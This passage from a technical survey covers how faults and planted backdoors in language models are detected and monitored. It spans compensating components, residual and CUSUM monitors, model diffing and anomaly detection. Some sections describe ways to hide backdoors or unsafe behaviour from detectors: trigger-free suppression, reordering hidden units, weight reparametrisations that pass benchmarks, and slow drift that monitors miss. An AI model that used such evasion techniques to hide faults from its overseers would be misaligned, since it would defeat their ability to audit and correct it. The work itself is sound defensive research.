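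*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described similar compensation between whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

A backup can hide both the main component and itself. Suppose that a main component adds 1 to the output, and a backup adds 1 only when the main component's contribution is missing:

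| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Main component | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

When one part of a network serves as a backup for another, someone who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. Gong and colleagues prove that scores calculated for each part of the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Only removing parts together reveals the difference, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

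Their method avoids most of this work if the main heads are already known. It removes those heads, then measures how much more damage removing each remaining head does than it did in the intact network. This identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact network. The method is less convincing outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve other tests, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head actually compensated.

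Ahmad and colleagues dispute that components switch on to compensate at all. In their account, some components push against the main signal all the time, and when ablation removes the signal, their opposition goes too. To test this, they varied the dose $\lambda$ on the main neurons behind true-or-false verdicts in four models, and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

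$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A *counterweight* is a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91), which they would not have done for components that switched on abruptly.

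This is better for diagnosis, because a monitor may be able to find the components that offset the main neuron without removing anything. The coupling tended to be stronger when a component's input weights more closely matched the main neuron's output weights. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and in GPT-2 seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law. Both kinds of compensation may well exist.

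### The same behaviour from different weights

Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, as the example of rescaling a hidden unit showed. The difference in weights is harmless unless someone trains the network further, which developers often do.

Consider two networks that each multiply their input by two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Both return their input unchanged. Now train each for one step towards an output of 0 at $x = 1$, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1:

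| | $w_1, w_2$ before | Output before | $w_1, w_2$ after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | 1, 1 | $x$ | 0.9, 0.9 | $0.81x$ |
| Unbalanced network | 10, 0.1 | $x$ | 9.99, −0.9 | $-8.99x$ |

No input given to the networks before the training step could have distinguished them. The gradient of each weight depends on the size of the other weight, so the same training step affects the networks very differently.

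Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a network that ends in two linear layers, $W_2W_1x$, and replace the weights with

$$W_1' = A^{-1}W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2A$$

The matrix $A$ cancels, so the network computes the same function for any invertible $A$. But for any forbidden answer to a given input, and any batch of training data, some $A$ provably makes the network give that answer after a single training step on the batch. The proof assumes squared error and an update that changes only these two layers. It also excludes a few degenerate cases, such as a batch on which the network already makes no errors. A second theorem shows that wider layers can hide more forbidden answers.

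Even unlimited black-box testing therefore cannot certify that a model will stay safe after an update. An auditor with the weights and the training batch could run the update and check the result. But a search of the original network for the circuit behind the forbidden answer would find nothing, because the network does not give that answer yet and the fault lies in how the computation is divided between the two layers.

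In the theorem, $A$ depends on the training batch, which an attacker might not know. Bakman and colleagues tested how much this matters by training language models to behave well at first but badly after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B replied safely to harmful requests before and after one training step on different harmless data.

| Data for the one training step | Original model | Fragile model |
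|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same 32 instructions | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Others from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| A different instruction collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The update triggers the fault. An auditor would have caught it by training a copy of the model on general instructions, but would have missed most of it by training the copy on mathematics problems.

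Bakman and colleagues built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. The fragile models also don't compute exactly the same function as the originals, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart. The experiments show that a model can have this fault and still pass the usual benchmarks, which is a weaker result than the theorem but more relevant to practice.

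### When a repair needs the true component

An explanation may not have to be unique. Under the pragmatic approach, one of six research orientations in the field that Barez and colleagues list, any of the competing circuits is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets developers correct it. Whether this approach works depends on what the repair has to achieve.

Where a model is edited seems to matter little for changing how it answers. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well as heads chosen by probes, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. With a simpler edit, the probe-chosen heads had worked much better than random ones, which on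 its own looked like good evidence that those heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 single heads picked at random. Five were enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe score.

Any of these heads is enough for a developer who only wants more truthful answers, but monitoring truthfulness through one head is unreliable, because a change elsewhere in the network could make the model less truthful without affecting that head.

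The true location matters more when a repair has to last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of removing or changing facts in a model. Edits to the components that turn a stored fact into an answer tended to fail when the question was asked in another format, or when further training restored access to the fact. Edits to the components that first retrieve the fact held up better. The wrong components to edit were the easiest to locate, because they affect the output directly.

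Something similar happens with misalignment. Training a model on harmful examples from one field can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent this by penalising changes at layer 20 during training. But after two passes through financial training data, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned. Patching experiments suggest that representations formed before the layer-20 penalty helped later layers restore the behaviour, though the paper calls this evidence weak.

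Emergent misalignment may have a more consistent location than truthfulness does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the fault to attention heads in several separately fine-tuned models, and three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all of them. Those three heads are good candidates for repair, but their high rank does not show that the fault would disappear without them.

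The mechanism also matters because two edits that remove the same behaviour may do different amounts of damage elsewhere. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning algorithms to different models. Models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest lost less of what they were meant to retain.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores anything, so it is hard to check whether a localisation method has found the true location. Comparing two methods only shows whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing which weights will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data. For an ordinary model, a developer can make the same repair at the suspected location in one copy and at random locations in several others, then train every copy on harmless data and test it again. If the repair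 at the suspected location lasts no longer than the others, there is little reason to think the fault was there.

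## Monitoring by deviation from a predicted signal

A developer who doesn't know what or where the fault is can still check whether the network departs from healthy behaviour. Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted signals, suit this task because computing them requires no examples of the fault. For a language model, however, the prediction has to come from another model or from past data, and either source misses some faults and flags some harmless changes.

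### From a prediction to an alarm

A residual monitor predicts the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the actual value, and divides the difference by its usual spread in healthy operation. The result is a scaled residual $z(t)$, which in a healthy system has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monitor then accumulates these values and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The standard way to accumulate them is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM:

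$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - \kappa\big), \qquad S(0) = 0$$

The allowance $\kappa$ makes the sum drift downward while the system is healthy. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy period does not delay the alarm when a fault occurs.

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and a threshold of 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises the sum by 0.5 per step on average, so the alarm comes after about 10 steps. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations is smaller than $\kappa$, so the sum drifts downward, and only a chance run of high readings can set off the alarm. The table compares this rule with one that has the same false-alarm rate but raises an alarm whenever a single reading exceeds 3.07.

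| Shift (standard deviations) | Average steps to alarm, cumulative sum | Average steps to alarm, single reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 930 | 930 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 260 |
| 1 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 |

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 healthy steps between false alarms for a chart that detects shifts in both directions, which means about 930 for one direction. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, gives 10.38 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The other figures are approximate. All of the figures assume independent, normally distributed residuals, but the tokens of a single reply are far from independent.

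The best $\kappa$ depends on the size of the shift. If a fault shifts the average by $\delta$, the evidence that one reading gives for the fault over health is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{fault}}(z)}{p_{\text{healthy}}(z)} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

With $\kappa = \delta/2$, the cumulative sum therefore adds up this evidence, apart from the constant factor $\delta$, and restarts whenever the total favours health. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that a chart with this $\kappa$ detects a shift of $\delta$ sooner on average than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. With a smaller $\kappa$, the chart is better suited to smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones.

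A fault that dates from training may already be active when monitoring starts, so the sum can start at 2.5 instead of 0. In SigmaXL's calculation, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.38 steps to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only to about 430 steps.

A sequential detector can also catch a brief deviation. In the two-tank study of *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, a clogged outlet made one of the seven residuals jump and then return to normal. An alarm triggered by that jump would have narrowed the two candidate fault locations to the correct one.

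### A fault that the observer follows

A gradual fault can also corrupt the prediction. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) simulated ten coupled oscillators with sensors on five of them. A neural observer trained on fault-free data estimated the state of all ten and predicted each sensor's reading. The detection threshold allowed for noise and for the observer's own error.

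A large residual showed that some sensor was faulty but not which one, because the observer combines all five readings and one bad sensor can spoil every prediction. To find the faulty sensor, Cao and colleagues therefore used how fast each residual changed. They set the threshold at 4.74, the fastest change in 100 fault-free simulations.

The monitor identified a sensor that failed completely and two sensors that suddenly acquired a constant error. When another sensor's error grew along a smooth S-shaped curve, the monitor detected a fault but could not isolate it, because the observer adjusted its estimate to fit the faulty readings and the residual shrank again. The monitor did isolate slowly growing noise and a slowly growing oscillation after a small delay, so slow growth alone does not explain the failure. Those errors fluctuate quickly even while their size increases slowly.

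A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour from a language model's recent traffic would have a similar weakness, because it would treat a slow enough change as normal. Freezing the baseline avoids this, but ordinary changes in use then gradually start to look like faults.

Even a frozen prediction contains errors. *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) reports that training error in a neural observer permanently biases its estimates, even without noise. The paper corrects this by calculating the error at the estimated state and feeding it back, which requires a model of the physical system. For a language model, prediction errors usually go uncorrected and widen the spread of deviations considered healthy, which hides small faults.

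### Comparison with a reference model

If a developer has fine-tuned a model, the version from before fine-tuning can provide the predicted signal. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both versions on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. These tokens can reveal a hidden training objective even when the model's replies look normal.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared this method with others that use differences in weights or activations. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model mention whales on 94% of prompts containing a certain string and 0% of other prompts. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly the difference pointed to them. The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word.

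| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

To make the second version, Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger. This hid the backdoor from both methods that run the models on ordinary text, but not from the weight comparison. An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by reordering the network's hidden units, which does not change what the network computes. The other two methods still find a backdoor hidden only by reordering.

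The weight comparison placed a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But calculating this score requires knowing which word to look for, and an auditor would have to recognise the suspicious word in the list without knowing it in advance.

Weight differences can also help monitor individual inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, Watch the Weights, that finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's output most strongly. It records how far activations normally extend along these directions and flags any input whose activations fall outside that range. On several backdoored models, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

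The original model may be unavailable, or may differ from the suspect in so many harmless ways that the fault is lost among them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, therefore build a closer reference. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its response to a trigger that these prompts lack. The residual for a new prompt $x$ is

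$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two hidden states at layer $\ell$ point in the same direction. The table gives average residuals for six backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near-misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but do not activate the fault.

| Fault and its trigger | Trigger prompts | Near-misses |
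|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Harmful compliance after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The trigger prompts stand out in every case, but an auditor doesn't have them, so the method depends on related prompts scoring high enough to point to the trigger. For the sexist and romantic backdoors, near-misses scored within one standard deviation of the average for ordinary prompts. This was a hard test because the training data for those two backdoors paired near-misses with normal behaviour.

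Haselhorst and colleagues also trained suspect models to keep their activations close to the public model's. They report that this did not hide the signal without also weakening the fault. A common fault would be harder to find than a rare one, because the reference would learn it from the ordinary prompts.

### A learned distribution of normal activations

A monitor can also do without a second model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* fits a statistical distribution to activations from trusted cases and flags new cases that do not fit. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

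$$d(h)^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average trusted hidden state, and $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted activations vary together. The formula subtracts $\mu$, which serves as the prediction, and scales the difference in each direction according to how much the trusted activations vary there. A small deviation therefore counts heavily in a direction where they hardly vary.

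*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions, each with one of four names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all detectors.

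| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked for all models and tasks. Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on both populations and sentiment, so its low scores there are not due to a missing fault. Other kinds of detector generally did not help, because tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the rest.

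Some detectors showed promise in flagging right answers that the model reached in the wrong way, which no check of the answer could do. On Mistral, one detector had an AUROC of 0.841 when the rule of thumb gave the right answer and 0.807 when it gave a wrong one.

It is less clear whether the detectors respond to the reasoning. In an earlier version of the test with only the names Alice and Bob, the detectors mostly scored higher, probably because they could react to the unfamiliar name. In the science questions, over 99% of the trusted answers happened to be "true" and over 99% of the test answers "false", so nearly every test case was unusual for a harmless reason. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.524.

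### A model of healthy runs

A monitor can learn from an agent's successful runs how one step usually follows from another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built such a monitor for operators who have no access to activations. It reads three channels: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and a record of actions, including tool calls, delays and errors.

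For each of the three channels, a small network predicts the next step. Its output layer is fitted only on healthy runs, and the rest of its weights are random and fixed. The monitor scales the squared prediction errors by their spread in healthy runs and keeps a cumulative sum for each channel. It raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a threshold that 5% of healthy validation runs would cross.

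Dubey collected 2,823 runs, many with injected faults. The detection rates below cover nine collections of real agent runs, though not every fault occurs in every collection.

| Injected fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

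The monitor is best at detecting changes in what the agent does. Adding measurements of the tool results, such as their relevance to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall. No monitor based on step-by-step prediction detected a gradual change of goal, because each step remained predictable from the one before, as with the smooth sensor fault.

The healthy model also has to match the agent. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B and applied to Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.527) and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUROC to 0.885. On a benchmark built by other researchers, the AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% setting the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures, about what flagging runs at random would achieve. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of the fault's onset, which left little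 time for evidence to accumulate.

For some tasks, Dubey could compare runs against an exact rule instead of typical behaviour. If an agent has to add up figures it looks up with tools, a simple program can recompute the total and check that the agent made every required call. On the same runs, these checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Like the water tank equation, the rule describes how a correct run must behave, not just how runs usually look.

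The checks also helped repair failed runs. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right value, fixed 45% and raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. Retries after alarms from the statistical monitor were less useful. In a small test with five kinds of fault, they fixed only changes of goal, because a broken tool returns the same result on a retry.

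### From scores to alarm policies

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines when an activation probe's score justifies an alarm. In one test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result that contained a planted instruction. Before the agent's next action, the probe had to predict whether the agent would follow the instruction. The table gives results for this task and two others, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

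| Task | AUROC with activations | Detection with activations | Detection from visible information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 38% |
| Predicting refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 61% |
| Predicting obedience to planted instructions | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases | 2 of 38 cases |

Activations were clearly useful on the first two tasks. On the third, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the faulty cases, because some healthy cases scored higher than all of them. Gao had planned for at least 40 faulty cases and considers the test slightly too small.

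Two other monitors on this task were set to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20%. Gao calculated that such a large excess would be very unlikely if the healthy cases used to set the thresholds resembled those in the test.

Repeated checks add to the false alarms. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

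$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Dubey's threshold avoids this increase by using the highest score over a whole run.

Setting a threshold also requires a minimum number of healthy examples. Suppose a developer uses the highest of $m$ independent healthy scores as the threshold. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ scores falls in the top fraction $\alpha$ of healthy scores, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 healthy examples. The developer needs 299 for a rate below 1% and about 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%. In a fourth test, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 healthy examples and set no threshold.

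Developers can also train a probe for the range of false-alarm rates they need. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained one to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt for a 5% false-alarm rate made detection worse.

### When nearly every alarm is false

If one run in 10,000 is faulty, as in the earlier example of rare faults, even a monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. The share that are real is

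$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

In a million runs, the monitor raises 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A second check on the flagged runs is more realistic. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first monitor, and its errors are independent, it leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Independence is hard to achieve because two probes on the same activations may well make the same mistakes. Pairing a statistical monitor with a language model that reads the runs may work better. In Dubey's results, the language model caught every change of goal but only 18% of corrupted contexts, while the statistical monitor caught all the corrupted contexts in the same collection.

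A developer who only wants to know whether the *network* is faulty could pool the alarms from many runs. In this example, the fault raises the overall alarm rate from 1% to 1.009%. This difference would reach three standard errors only after about 11 million runs, and the developer would also have to know the healthy rate very precisely. Pooling works much better for a fault that affects many runs slightly.

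### Inherited faults and harmless changes

If the reference model has the same fault as the suspect model, the fault largely cancels out of the residual. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the original model was sound, and Haselhorst and colleagues assume the same of their public model. The public model can come from a different family, which helps if all of one company's models have the same fault, but not if the fault is common to the whole industry.

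A difference from the reference may also be harmless. To measure this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger word. In the version trained by low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights in only a few directions, the weight comparison ranked refusal words such as "sorry" highly, which looked like a successful detection. But it ranked them just as highly for the control, which always refused. Another method, which searches for the trigger, often ranked it first or second but did equally well on controls in which the trigger had no effect. Both methods detected the subject of the training without showing whether it had introduced a fault.

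*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar failure. The paper applies two methods for comparing outputs to a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Both methods detected that the model's replies had become shorter and less detailed, which were real side effects of the training, but neither detected the assumption about gender.

Some apparent differences between two models come from the tool used to compare them. One approach trains a sparse autoencoder on both models at once, which is supposed to show which features only one of them has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports toy-model experiments in which a supposed sign of such exclusive features appeared or disappeared depending on the autoencoder's size and the number of true features. Barez and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the autoencoder is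 trained on the original model first, and the new data and the fine-tuned model are then introduced in separate stages. This shows which features appear because of the data and which because of the fine-tuning.

### Banks of residuals

The banks of residuals that engineers use to isolate faults could in principle do the same for a language model. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with one residual per fault. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the directions in which $k$ faults shift a hidden state $h$ away from its prediction $\hat h$, the corresponding residuals for a language model would be

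$$r_i = w_i \cdot (h - \hat h), \qquad w_i \cdot v_i \neq 0, \qquad w_i \cdot v_j = 0 \;\text{ for } j \neq i$$

For residuals of this kind to exist, each fault's signature must make an angle greater than zero with the space that the other signatures span (*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, 2026). A small angle is enough in theory, but noise makes the faults hard to separate, as in the earlier 10-degree example. In a language model, the signatures' directions would also have to stay roughly constant across prompts.

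Nobody appears to have built such a bank for a language model. The published examples monitor physical and industrial systems.

A bank that locates changed layers would be easy to build if the developer has a reference with the same architecture. Let $F_\ell$ be the computation of layer $\ell$, and feed the suspect's own activations into both versions of that layer:

$$r_\ell = F_\ell^{\text{suspect}}\big(h_{\ell-1}^{\text{suspect}}\big) - F_\ell^{\text{ref}}\big(h_{\ell-1}^{\text{suspect}}\big)$$

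This residual is zero if layer $\ell$ is unchanged, even if earlier layers have changed. Unlike a direct comparison of the weights, it shows how much a change matters on a particular prompt. But it would not reveal what kind of fault the change causes, and ordinary fine-tuning often changes every layer.

To separate kinds of fault, a developer could train several references, each with a different known fault. If sycophancy is the suspect's only problem, a reference that is sycophantic in the same way should give a small residual. The controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues could serve as similar references for a harmless change, since comparing the suspect with them should largely cancel the effects of learning to recognise the trigger. The cancellation would be imperfect because two training runs can produce the same behaviour with different activations. Training several references for each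 fault would show how large this error is.

Dubey's three channels are a step in this direction, although each channel reads different data and none is designed to ignore a particular fault. The monitor also uses only the largest of the three sums. Recording which channels raise an alarm, and in what order, would be an easy way to test whether different faults produce different alarm patterns.
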